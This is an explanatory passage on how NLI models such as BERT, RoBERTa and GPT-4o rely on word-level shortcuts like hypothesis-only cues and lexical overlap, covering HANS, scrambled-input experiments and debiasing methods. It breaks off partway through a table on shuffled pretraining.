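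SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their sample hypotheses describe two dogs as "animals outdoors" and add the purpose "to catch a stick", and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that writers copied both strategies.

Even the length of the hypothesis helps predict the label, and scrambling doesn't change it. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

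### From word counts to a label

To find words that give the label away, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each label *l* occurs among the hypotheses that contain a word *w*:

*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

The table applies this to five words from SNLI. The numbers of occurrences and the shares come from the paper, and the counts in the last two columns follow from them.

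| Word | Occurrences | Predicted label | Share with that label | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 108 | contradiction | 0.88 | 95 | 13 |
| Nobody | 52 | contradiction | 1.00 | 52 | 0 |
| tall | 44 | neutral | 0.93 | 41 | 3 |
| no | 31 | contradiction | 0.84 | 26 | 5 |
| instrument | 20 | entailment | 0.90 | 18 | 2 |

A rule that predicts each word's most common label would be right 232 times out of 255, or 91% of the time. Guessing would be right about 85 times.

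Most hypotheses contain several words, and their clues can conflict. A simple classifier called Naive Bayes treats each word as separate evidence. If the three labels are equally common, it multiplies the words' shares for each label and then rescales the products to add up to 1. Take the hypothesis "A tall man is sleeping", and suppose that the other three words carry no information and that the remaining share of each clue word is split evenly between the other two labels. The products are:

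- entailment: 0.035 × 0.06 = 0.0021
- neutral: 0.93 × 0.06 = 0.0558
- contradiction: 0.035 × 0.88 = 0.0308

After rescaling, neutral has a probability of 63%, contradiction 35% and entailment 2%. The classifier would assign the same probabilities to "sleeping man A is tall", because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product.

Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the strongest clue words, such as those in the table, are fairly rare, so the classifiers' accuracy must come from many different clues. To avoid giving too much weight to words seen only a few times, they added 100 to every count before ranking the words. A word seen five times, always in entailments, then has a share of 105/305, or 34%, hardly more than chance. A word seen 5,000 times, always with the same label, has a share of 5,100/5,300, or 96%.

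Contradiction seems to be the easiest label to predict from the words alone. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the top features that a hypothesis-only model learned for contradiction on SNLI were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Its average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

A high hypothesis-only score doesn't always mean that the dataset is flawed. In one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, the task is to judge whether the participants in an event had certain properties. Their model correctly accepted a hypothesis that some experts were sentient and rejected a hypothesis that a campaign was sentient. Anyone could make both judgments from general knowledge, without the premise.

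### How strong the clues are now

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the hypothesis-only test in November 2026 with a classifier that counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 54.3% on MNLI, close to the 2018 results, and 42.0 to 43.1% on the three rounds of ANLI. Guessing scores 33.3% on both, so the classifier beat guessing by less than half as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Writers for ANLI had to fool a strong model, and that requirement evidently removed many of the clues in the wording, but not all.

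On RTE, the classifier scored 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Yet RoBERTa-base kept about a third of its above-chance accuracy on this task when both sentences were scrambled. Clues in the hypothesis are therefore unlikely to explain that result, and the model was probably comparing the words of the two sentences.

On MNLI, these clues could explain much more. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on scrambled MNLI pairs is an estimated 67 to 68%, or about 34 points above chance. The word-count classifier, which uses no premises, is 21 points above chance, about three-fifths as much. This doesn't prove that RoBERTa uses the same clues. The classifier also counts pairs of neighbouring words, most of which scrambling would break up, so a classifier that counted only single words might score a little lower.

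Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested where the clues come from. They had two LLMs write two sets of hypotheses for new premises, one following MNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The classifier trained on MNLI correctly labelled 65.5% of the 168 pairs in the first set but only 41.9% of the 148 in the second. A negation word appeared in 39% of the contradictions in the first set and in none of those in the second. With samples this small, each score has a margin of error of seven or eight points, but the gap between them is too large to be chance.

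Replacing crowd workers with LLMs doesn't stop the label from being predictable from the hypothesis alone if the instructions stay the same. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers did well on hypotheses written by LLMs. Classifiers trained on one LLM's hypotheses did much better on those from other LLMs than on SNLI's, which people wrote. This suggests that different LLMs produce similar wording patterns.

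### Words that both sentences share

Measuring lexical overlap requires both sentences, but not their word order. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. Crowd workers probably wrote many of these entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs for each of the three labels. In about 88 entailment pairs and four others, every word of the hypothesis would also be in the premise. A rule that labels all such pairs as entailment would be right about 96% of the time, but it would apply to only about 92 of the 3,000 pairs. Partial overlap is more common but predicts the label less reliably.

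In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the same pattern in MNLI's training data and found 2,158 pairs that fit the rule and 261 that break it, so the rule is right 89% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could get these right, still ignoring word order, by answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 exceptions, among hundreds of thousands of pairs, from which a model could learn that the overlap rule is unsound. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to adopt the rule, and built a test set called HANS from pairs that reveal whether a model uses it.

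A model that ignores word order can do much better if it matches related words as well as identical ones. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, a model that averaged the word vectors in each sentence scored only 54.0% on SNLI, compared with 84.8% for InferSent. The averaging model did worse than the classifiers that never saw the premise, so it must have lost much of the information in the words themselves, and the 31-point gap doesn't show how much the task depends on word order. The decomposable attention model, which ignores word order but compares individual words across the two sentences, scored 86.3%.

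On MNLI, Gururangan and colleagues measured 72.0% for the decomposable attention model. That is higher than RoBERTa-large's estimated accuracy on scrambled pairs.

### Hypotheses made from the premise

Gupta and colleagues tested how RoBERTa-base responds to these clues by replacing the hypothesis with new text. CopySort uses the premise's words in alphabetical order, and CopyOne uses only the premise word with the highest importance score. For both, they counted how often the model predicted entailment, the label that overlap suggests.

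The third test imitates the habits of the dataset's writers. The researchers took an older kind of translation system, which learns which phrases in one language tend to correspond to phrases in another, and trained it to "translate" premises into hypotheses. They trained a separate system for each label, so a pair labelled entailment got a new hypothesis from the system trained only on entailments. Because the systems had little training data, their output was often ungrammatical and off topic.

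| New hypothesis | Answer counted | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise in alphabetical order (CopySort) | entailment | 90.5% | 81.3% |
| One word from the premise (CopyOne) | entailment | 80.4% | 83.7% |
| Translation system's output | original label | 57.0% | 65.6% |

The shared words must explain the CopySort result, because RoBERTa does not simply answer entailment whenever the hypothesis is garbled. When the hypotheses in MNLI were shuffled, it kept its original label for 79.4% of pairs. Only about a third of the original labels were entailment, so if it had answered entailment for 90% of the shuffled pairs, it could have kept its label for at most about 43%.

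CopySort still doesn't show what the model does with those words. Someone who put the sorted words back in order would recover the premise, and every sentence entails itself, so entailment would be a sensible answer. CopyOne is more informative because a single word can't be rearranged into the premise. The crowd workers who judged whether the altered text made sense rejected all the CopyOne examples. But a one-word hypothesis is also very short, and about half of SNLI's hypotheses with five tokens or fewer are entailments, so length could have contributed to the result, at least on SNLI.

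Agreement with the original label is lower in the translation test, at about 36% on MNLI and 48% on SNLI after correcting for chance. Gupta and colleagues take the gap between the two datasets as a sign that the MNLI model depended less on statistical clues, which fits the lower hypothesis-only scores on MNLI.

In one MNLI example, the premise describes internal control as a cycle of activity with no defined beginning or end. The system trained on entailments produced "The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning", and RoBERTa predicted entailment with 95% probability. The word "not" usually points to contradiction, but the premise also contains both "not" and "beginning". The prediction evidently depends on several clues rather than a single word. The test can't separate the effect of overlap from that of label-specific phrases. Crowd workers also found about a fifth of the system's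 sentences comprehensible, so some of the agreement may be justified.

### Training on scrambled sentences

If the labels depend little on word order, a model should be able to learn the task from scrambled examples. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on scrambled text and tested it on intact MNLI pairs. It scored 84.6%, compared with 87.3% after training on intact text. On SNLI, the scores were 89.4% and 90.7%.

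Sinha and colleagues scrambled both sentences in every MNLI training pair. They used one scramble per pair, so the amount of training data stayed the same, and left the training settings unchanged. The table shows accuracy on intact text.

| Model and test set | Trained on intact pairs | Trained on scrambled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 90.6 | 87.7 |
| BART-large, MNLI | 90.2 | 86.2 |
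| DistilBERT, MNLI | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, ANLI round 1 | 45.6 | 36.7 |
| BART-large, ANLI round 1 | 45.5 | 33.6 |

RoBERTa-large learned to label intact MNLI pairs almost as well when trained on scrambled sentences as on normal ones, keeping 95% of its above-chance accuracy. Correct word order in the training examples made little difference, so the model can't be learning much about word order from them, and in that sense MNLI hardly requires it.

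A normally trained RoBERTa still uses word order. Its accuracy falls by about 23 points when the test pairs are scrambled, but by only three when the training pairs are scrambled instead. Neither change would lower the accuracy of a model that ignored order.

Pretraining can explain the difference. Before fine-tuning on NLI pairs, RoBERTa had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text, where word order helps, and fine-tuning changes the network only to a limited extent. A pretrained network might therefore learn from scrambled pairs that conflicting words suggest contradiction, and still use word order when the test sentences are unscrambled. Similarly, someone who already reads English could learn what the three labels mean from scrambled examples and apply them to ordinary sentences.

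But the model also learned about words in pretraining, and that knowledge alone might explain the 87.7%. Testing the scramble-trained model on scrambled MNLI pairs would show how much knowledge of words and knowledge of their order each contribute. A score close to 87.7% would mean the words are enough, while a much lower score would mean the model uses word order on the intact pairs.

The ANLI results suggest that word order in the training sentences matters more for difficult pairs. When trained on scrambled sentences, RoBERTa-large and BART-large both fell to within a few points of chance on ANLI's first round. Neither model had seen ANLI examples in training. Training on intact MNLI pairs apparently taught them something that helps with ANLI pairs but barely improves scores on MNLI's own test set.

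### How much information the words carry

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, directly measured how much the words of SNLI reveal about the label. Their measure counts only the information that a given family of models, such as BERT-base with all its possible weights, can use. Ordinary information theory doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. For example, an encrypted sentence contains as much information as the original, but a model that can't decrypt it can't use any of that information.

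The calculation requires two fine-tuned models. One, *g*, gets an empty input and can learn only how common each label is. The other, *g*′, gets the real input *x*. For an example with gold label *y*, the usable information in bits is

PVI(*x* → *y*) = log₂ *g*′[*x*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[∅](*y*)

where *g*′[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the model with the input gives to the gold label, and *g*[∅](*y*) is the probability without it. If the labels are equally common, *g* gives each a probability of 1/3. Suppose reading the pair raises the gold label's probability to 0.9. The gain is log₂ 0.9 − log₂ (1/3), or about 1.43 bits. The maximum is 1.58 bits, for complete certainty. If the probability falls to 0.1, the result is −1.74 bits, meaning that the input misled the model. The average over a test set gives the usable information in the dataset.

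To find out where the information is, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the input and fine-tuned a new model on each version. They shuffled the tokens, removed one of the two sentences, or kept only the tokens the two sentences share. The table gives the results in bits for BERT-base on SNLI, with the average over the three labels in the last column.

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
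|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.187 |
| Shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.113 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.570 |
| Shared tokens only | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.297 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.000 |

In SNLI, shuffled pairs still contained 94% of the information that BERT could use in intact ones, so a model trained on scrambled text can get nearly all of it from the words alone.

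This loss is much smaller than the agreement experiments would suggest. The same calculation that gave 67 to 68% for RoBERTa-large on scrambled MNLI gives about 72% on scrambled SNLI, down from 87.9%. Bits and accuracy aren't directly comparable, and the models differ, but part of that 16-point drop probably isn't due to missing information. The model had never seen scrambled text in training, so it may have been worse at using the words in an unfamiliar order.

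The premise alone doesn't help predict the label, because SNLI's writers wrote a hypothesis for each label from the same caption. The hypothesis alone provides about half of the usable information. Tokens shared by the premise and hypothesis help most with entailment, but for every label they provide less information than the whole hypothesis.

Shuffled pairs provide 0.54 bits more information about the label than the hypothesis alone, even though the hypothesis-only model was given its sentence in the correct order. The extra information must come from comparing the words of the two sentences, whether by the crude overlap rule or by matching related words.

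## What happens when word order alone decides the answer?

"The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge", although the two sentences contain exactly the same words. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues gave a BERT model trained on MNLI a thousand pairs like this, and it labelled practically all of them entailment. Both sentences in each pair make sense, and only the word order shows that the first doesn't entail the second. Scrambled text can't expose this mistake as clearly, because it's debatable whether a scrambled pair has a correct label.

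Other models do much better. A RoBERTa model trained on the same data gets about 80% of similar pairs right, and GPT-4o scored 82% on the full test set in 2025 with no training on the task.

### Comparisons with the nouns swapped

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) had already applied the idea to comparisons in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*. The words of the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" can form a hypothesis that follows from it (the premise itself) or one that contradicts it ("The man is more cheerful than the woman"). A bag-of-words model has to give both hypotheses the same label, so it can't score above 50%. The recurrent network InferSent scored 50.4%, labeling most pairs of both kinds as entailment.

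In a second version, the hypotheses used "less" instead of "more". InferSent again scored about 50%, this time apparently because it treated the opposites "more" and "less" as a sign of contradiction, whatever the order of the nouns.

Both habits work well on SNLI, InferSent's training data. Only 8.5% of the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the most word overlap are contradictions. When Dasgupta and colleagues retrained InferSent on SNLI plus 40,000 comparisons, its accuracy on new comparisons rose from 45% to over 99%, and its SNLI score stayed at about 85%. The network was able to use word order in comparisons, but little in SNLI required it.

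### The three rules that HANS tests

McCoy and colleagues wanted to cover more than one construction. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three unsound rules that a model could pick up from MNLI:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only its words. By this rule, "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors."
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.
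- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept", but the "if" leaves open whether the artist slept.

Each rule is a special case of the one before it, so McCoy and colleagues kept the results separate by excluding from each group any pair that also fitted a narrower rule.

The pairs in HANS come from templates. One subsequence template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. Filling the slots gives "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran." The correct label is the same whichever words fill the slots. Each of the three rules gives the right answer on five of its templates and the wrong answer on the other five. Each template has 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000 in total, and a model that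 always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs, such as judges, doctors and "saw", that still make sense when the subject and object are swapped. Otherwise, a model could reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" as absurd without looking at the premise. They also used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

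On the half of HANS where the rules give the right answer, BERT scored 95 to 99%. On the other half, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent. ESIM, which processes words in order, scored no more than 2% on any of the three. The decomposable attention model, which ignores word order, did about as badly.

BERT's few successes came from particular templates. It got none of the subject–object swaps right, but 39% of the time it recognised that sentences like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" don't entail ones like "The actor saw the doctor." Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced," it recognised about half the time that they don't entail that the doctor resigned, but almost never that they don't entail that the lawyer danced.

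People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76%, excluding the 105 of 200 who failed easy control questions, and three linguists scored 97%. The remaining crowd workers were about equally accurate on the two halves (75% and 77%), so they probably weren't following the three rules.

### Swaps in ordinary sentences

HANS sentences are artificial, and people rarely write phrases like "the lawyers by the actors". Pham and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping nouns in ordinary test sentences, and 85.9% of correct RTE answers stayed the same.

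Some of those answers should have stayed the same, because half of the pairs were labeled "not entailment", and swapping two nouns in a hypothesis that doesn't follow rarely makes it follow. But even if the models kept their answer for all of those pairs, they must also have kept it for (85.9 − 50) / 50, or about 72%, of the entailed pairs. On QNLI, the same calculation gives 89%. Neither figure is an error rate, because some swaps preserve the entailment, such as changing "bread and butter" to "butter and bread".

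*Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (2018), by Nie, Wang and Bansal, looks for difficult pairs in existing datasets instead of writing new ones. They keep the pairs for which a bag-of-words model assigns a high probability to a wrong label, so the words alone suggest the wrong answer. On standard tests, removing a model's recurrent layers or shuffling the words during training had lowered accuracy only slightly, but the selected pairs did separate simple bag-of-words models from models that use grammatical structure. The method probably also selects mislabelled pairs, because a bag-of-words model that confidently predicts the right answer will be counted as wrong if the gold label is a mistake.

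### Is the training data to blame?

MNLI contains few pairs that break the overlap rule, so training rarely penalizes a model for following it. If that is the cause, adding such pairs to the training data should help.

McCoy and colleagues tried this first, retraining the models on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, none of them test pairs. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on all three non-entailed groups. The decomposable attention model scored 100% for constituent, 74% for subsequence and only 26% for lexical overlap. A model with no access to word order can learn that "if" makes a clause uncertain, but it can't learn who called whom. So the lexical overlap group is the real test of word order, and a model can score well on the constituent group without using word order.

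To test whether the models had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues also withheld some templates from training. BERT scored 100% on subject–object swaps it had never trained on, but 0% on pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers." Training on the full set of extra pairs also raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed comparisons in Dasgupta and colleagues' test, from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

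Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples to compare two explanations of BERT's failure. BERT may never have learned the relevant grammar in pretraining, in which case it would need many examples of each construction. Or it may know the grammar, but MNLI doesn't show it that grammar matters for this task, in which case a few examples of one construction should improve its answers on others.

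They took hypotheses from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and used each as a new premise. They swapped the premise's subject and object to make the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair non-entailment. The largest set had 1,215 such pairs, compared with about 300,000 in the MNLI training data they used. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS in percent, before and after they added this set to the training data.

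| HANS pairs | Entailed, before | Entailed, after | Non-entailed, before | Non-entailed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swap | – | – | 19 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrases | 100 | 86 | 41 | 89 |
| Relative clauses | 99 | 89 | 33 | 83 |
| Passives | 100 | 67 | 1 | 13 |
| All subsequence pairs | 99 | 85 | 5 | 23 |
| All constituent pairs | 99 | 97 | 13 | 18 |

The first four rows belong to the lexical overlap group. Across the whole group, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73%, and a set of just 405 swapped pairs raised it nearly as much. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

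Min and colleagues take the gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses as evidence for the second explanation, because none of the added pairs taught those constructions. But part of the gain comes from a general shift away from answering "entailment", which also made BERT worse on entailed pairs. On passives, it lost 33 points on entailed pairs and gained 12 on non-entailed ones. A general shift can't explain the perfect score on subject–object swaps, since the same model still answered "entailment" for 77% of the overlap pairs where that was correct. So BERT learned that swapping subject and object matters, but it's less clear how much it learned about other constructions.

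The type of extra example matters. Min and colleagues also added pairs in which they had shuffled both sentences and assigned a random label, to teach BERT that it can't draw reliable conclusions from words without their order. This made no consistent difference. Unlike swapped pairs, these pairs don't show how word order affects meaning.

Training data can create the overlap rule as well as remove it. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained the language model Llama-2-7B to label MNLI pairs, then trained it further on pairs written by another copy of the same model. In one version, they selected these pairs so that every entailed hypothesis used only words from its premise and no other hypothesis did. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS fell towards zero. Training on unselected pairs from the same source had no consistent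 effect.

### BERT and RoBERTa in 2026

But the fine-tuning data can't be the whole cause, because two models trained on it can behave very differently. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The table gives accuracy on the three non-entailed groups, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The debiased rows give results for the training method that worked best on HANS overall.

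| Model and training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 52.4 |
| BERT, debiased | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 34.7 ± 0.9 | 65.0 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, debiased | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 39.8 ± 6.8 | 55.2 ± 3.8 | 78.6 |

With ordinary training, RoBERTa correctly classifies about eight times as many non-entailed overlap pairs as BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to its stronger pretraining. A model that already represents sentence structure well may need only the few counterexamples in MNLI to drop the overlap rule. RoBERTa still scores below 50% on the other two groups, so it hasn't dropped all three rules.

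BERT's 9.5% average is unreliable, since the standard deviation is larger than the average. McCoy and colleagues got 16% for the same group from one BERT model, and Min and colleagues started from 28%, an average of 100 training runs. The studies used different training settings, but the 100 runs differed only in the final layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. All these models score roughly 84% on MNLI. A BERT that follows the overlap rule does about as well on MNLI as one that partly avoids it, so chance events in training can determine which one results.

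RoBERTa's result also shows that a model can use word order when it helps and still give a confident answer when the order is nonsense. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled MNLI hypotheses, RoBERTa-base kept its label slightly more often than BERT-base did, so by that test it looks at least as insensitive to word order. But RoBERTa is far more accurate than BERT on sensible sentences where order decides the answer.

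### Training against the shortcut

The debiased rows in the table come from a variant of a method called product of experts. It starts with a deliberately simple model that sees only shortcuts, such as whether more than half of the words overlap. During training, the method multiplies this model's probabilities by those of the main model and rescales them to add up to 1:

*p*(label) ∝ *p*_main(label) × *p*_shortcut(label)

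Suppose a pair has high overlap, and the shortcut model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main model gives each label 1/3, the combined probabilities are also 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Training then changes the main model only a little if the gold label is entailment, because the combined prediction is already good, but a lot if the gold label is neutral, because the error is large. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that the shortcut gets wrong. In testing, it is used without the shortcut model.

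Ravuru and Srivastava's variant also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and shortcut, such as a contradiction with high overlap. It raised the overall HANS score by 12.6 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa, and lowered BERT's MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. They report that accuracy on the entailed half of HANS stayed above 97% for all methods but one. But their overall score for this method implies about 93% for BERT, so it probably caused BERT to wrongly reject some entailed pairs.

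Debiasing can also backfire. Another method trains a model once, then gives the examples it got wrong more weight in a second round of training. This raised BERT's HANS score by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, work on the model's internal representations instead. They first train a small, weak model, on the assumption that it will rely on shortcuts, and note which training pairs it gets wrong. Then, for each pair it got right, they blend in the representation of a randomly chosen pair that has the same label but that it got wrong:

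*z* = (1 − λ) *f*(*x*ᵢ) + λ *f*(*x*ⱼ)

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the vector for the easy pair, *f*(*x*ⱼ) is the vector for the difficult one, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For example, an entailed pair with high overlap might get up to half of its vector from an entailed pair with little overlap. Overlap then becomes a weaker clue to the label, and the model has to rely on features that both pairs share.

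This raised overall HANS accuracy for all eight of the larger models. RoBERTa-large went from 74.7% to 80.1%, and the 3-billion-weight version of T5 went from 78.9% to 84.5%. The medium-sized GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, went from 61.2% to 67.8%. The gains are similar in size, so the method is still useful for larger models, but none of these models reached the 97% that linguists scored.

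### A prompted LLM

Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, compared a fine-tuned BERT with GPT-4o, which received only a prompt. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, where it answered "entailment" 94.7% of the time. GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. These scores imply that BERT got about 7% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right and GPT-4o got at least 64% right, the minimum if it got every entailed pair right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

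GPT-4o scored 82%, above the crowd workers' 76%, but it still made more mistakes on these simple sentences than on MNLI's more varied ones. The researchers also tried adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, showing for instance who did what to whom. Accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. The graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made GPT-4o more likely to reject entailment. This helps on HANS, which is full of near-identical sentences, but leads to errors when a hypothesis restates the premise in other words.

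## Do the models lack word-order information, or not use it?

For the most part, the models have word-order information but make little use of it in NLI. The clearest evidence comes from CoLA, the grammar task, on which Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained encoders as on their other tasks. When they shuffled single words, the CoLA classifiers correctly rejected most of the sentences as ungrammatical and so kept only 50.7% of their original correct answers, about chance level, while the QNLI classifiers kept 89.4%. Even when they shuffled three-word groups, the CoLA classifiers kept only 56.4%.

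Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the same contrast in November 2026. The table compares CoLA with STS-B, a task in which models score how similar two sentences are. The figures are correlations with the correct answers, multiplied by 100, so 100 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Encoder | CoLA, intact | CoLA, shuffled | STS-B, intact | STS-B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 56.4 | 1.1 | 88.4 | 86.1 |
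| RoBERTa-base | 58.8 | 1.7 | 89.9 | 85.2 |
| ModernBERT-base | 58.9 | 2.8 | 89.2 | 81.7 |
| XLM-R-base | 43.5 | 2.4 | 86.3 | 84.6 |

Both classifiers in each row start from the same pretrained network, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning task. CoLA rewards a network for detecting bad word order, while STS-B hardly does.

CoLA is limited evidence, because a model can reject "rock the throws Sam" just because "the throws" is an unlikely word pair, without representing who threw what. But a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI correctly classified about 80% of the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, so at least some encoders can use word order to work out meaning.

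### Word importance and word matching

To find out what the classifiers relied on, Pham and colleagues used LIME, which hides random sets of words and estimates how much each word adds to the classifier's confidence. Each word gets a score between −1 and 1. If a classifier relied on context, a word should usually matter less after the words around it changed. The average size of the scores fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE. On the other four tasks, including QNLI, it changed by only about 0.008.

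These averages cover 100 examples per task, all of which RoBERTa labelled correctly in five different shuffles, so they leave out examples it mislabelled after shuffling. An average can also stay the same while importance moves from one word to another, but in the published examples, at least, the same words stayed important. In the question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions, "manage" and "missions" stood out before and after the shuffle.

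The text paired with this question contains the word "managed", and part of RoBERTa links it to "manage". Each transformer layer has attention heads, which compute how much information every token takes from every other. RoBERTa-base has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. For each of 5,000 QNLI examples, Pham and colleagues looked for the head that put the most weight on similar words in the question and the text. In about 58% of the examples, they found at least three pairs of identical or nearly identical words, with no more than four single-letter edits in total across the pairs.

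Only 15 heads did this matching, and three of them did 87% of it. The same three did 76 to 89% of the matching in the classifiers for RTE and two paraphrase tasks, so they probably began doing it in pretraining. Like the soft alignment in the decomposable attention model, these heads match words regardless of their position, which helps explain why so many answers stay the same when the words are shuffled.

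The researchers then switched off all 15 matching heads. Accuracy on the intact QNLI examples, which was 100% by selection, fell to 75.5%, compared with 97.0% after they switched off 15 random heads, so the matching heads clearly matter. Without them, RoBERTa was right on about 91% of a sample of "entailment" pairs, but on 78% of an equal mix of both labels. That implies about 65% on the "not entailment" pairs, so losing the heads pushed the model towards "entailment". RoBERTa may use these heads partly to detect question words that have no match in the text, rather than just to treat matched words as evidence of "entailment".

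### Do the models rebuild part of the sentence?

Models can match words without using word order, but they might also recover some of it from fragments that survive the shuffle. Sinha and colleagues tested whether such fragments explain which scrambles a model accepts, meaning it assigns them the gold label. They used BLEU-2, a machine-translation score that here reflects how many neighbouring word pairs a scramble shares with the original.

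The transformers accepted more scrambles as BLEU-2 rose. The researchers also tried keeping 25%, 50% or 75% of a sentence's words together before shuffling, and acceptance rose steadily with the amount of overlap. But even when BLEU-2 was between 0 and 0.15, the lowest range, the transformers accepted 66% of the scrambles, twice the chance rate. Surviving word pairs therefore explain only part of the effect. Gupta and colleagues' results support this, since their shuffles left no original pair together and RoBERTa still kept most of its labels.

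A scramble can also put a word in familiar surroundings without restoring its actual neighbours. For example, "river" may end up next to a "the" that belonged to another noun. The part-of-speech patterns that Sinha and colleagues recorded in the training data capture this. For each word *w*, they compared the *k* parts of speech most common nearby in training with the *k* most common around *w* in a particular sentence:

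β(*w*) = (number of parts of speech in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

Suppose *k* is 4 and "river" usually has determiners, adjectives, prepositions and nouns nearby. If a scramble puts it near a determiner, a preposition, a noun and a verb, three of the four match and β is 0.75. A sentence's score is the average β of its words. The researchers divided the scramble's score by the original sentence's score, so a ratio near 1 means the scramble matches the usual pattern about as well as the original does.

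Acceptance rose with this ratio only in the transformers. Sinha and colleagues speculate that these models roughly reconstruct the sentence from what they have learned about each word's usual neighbours. A simpler possibility is that the models just handle scrambles with typical neighbourhoods better, because these look more like the training text and probably also keep more of the original word pairs.

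The models seem unlikely to fully reconstruct the original word order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that the drop in GLUE performance from shuffling becomes small or disappears if a language model first puts the shuffled words in a likely order. A classifier that already did this internally would have gained little from that step.

### Pretraining on shuffled text

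An encoder could learn about word order in pretraining or in fine-tuning. To separate the two, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained RoBERTa-base from scratch on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within every sentence. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary text. For comparison, they pretrained other models with groups of four words kept together, with the position vectors removed, or with the text replaced by words drawn at random according to their frequency.

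The table shows accuracy in percent. The task in PAWS is to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases, and the sentences in many pairs differ by a word swap.

| Pretraining | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 86.1 | 92.5 | 73.6 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled, some four-word groups kept | 83.8 | 91.7 | 70.9 | 94.3 |
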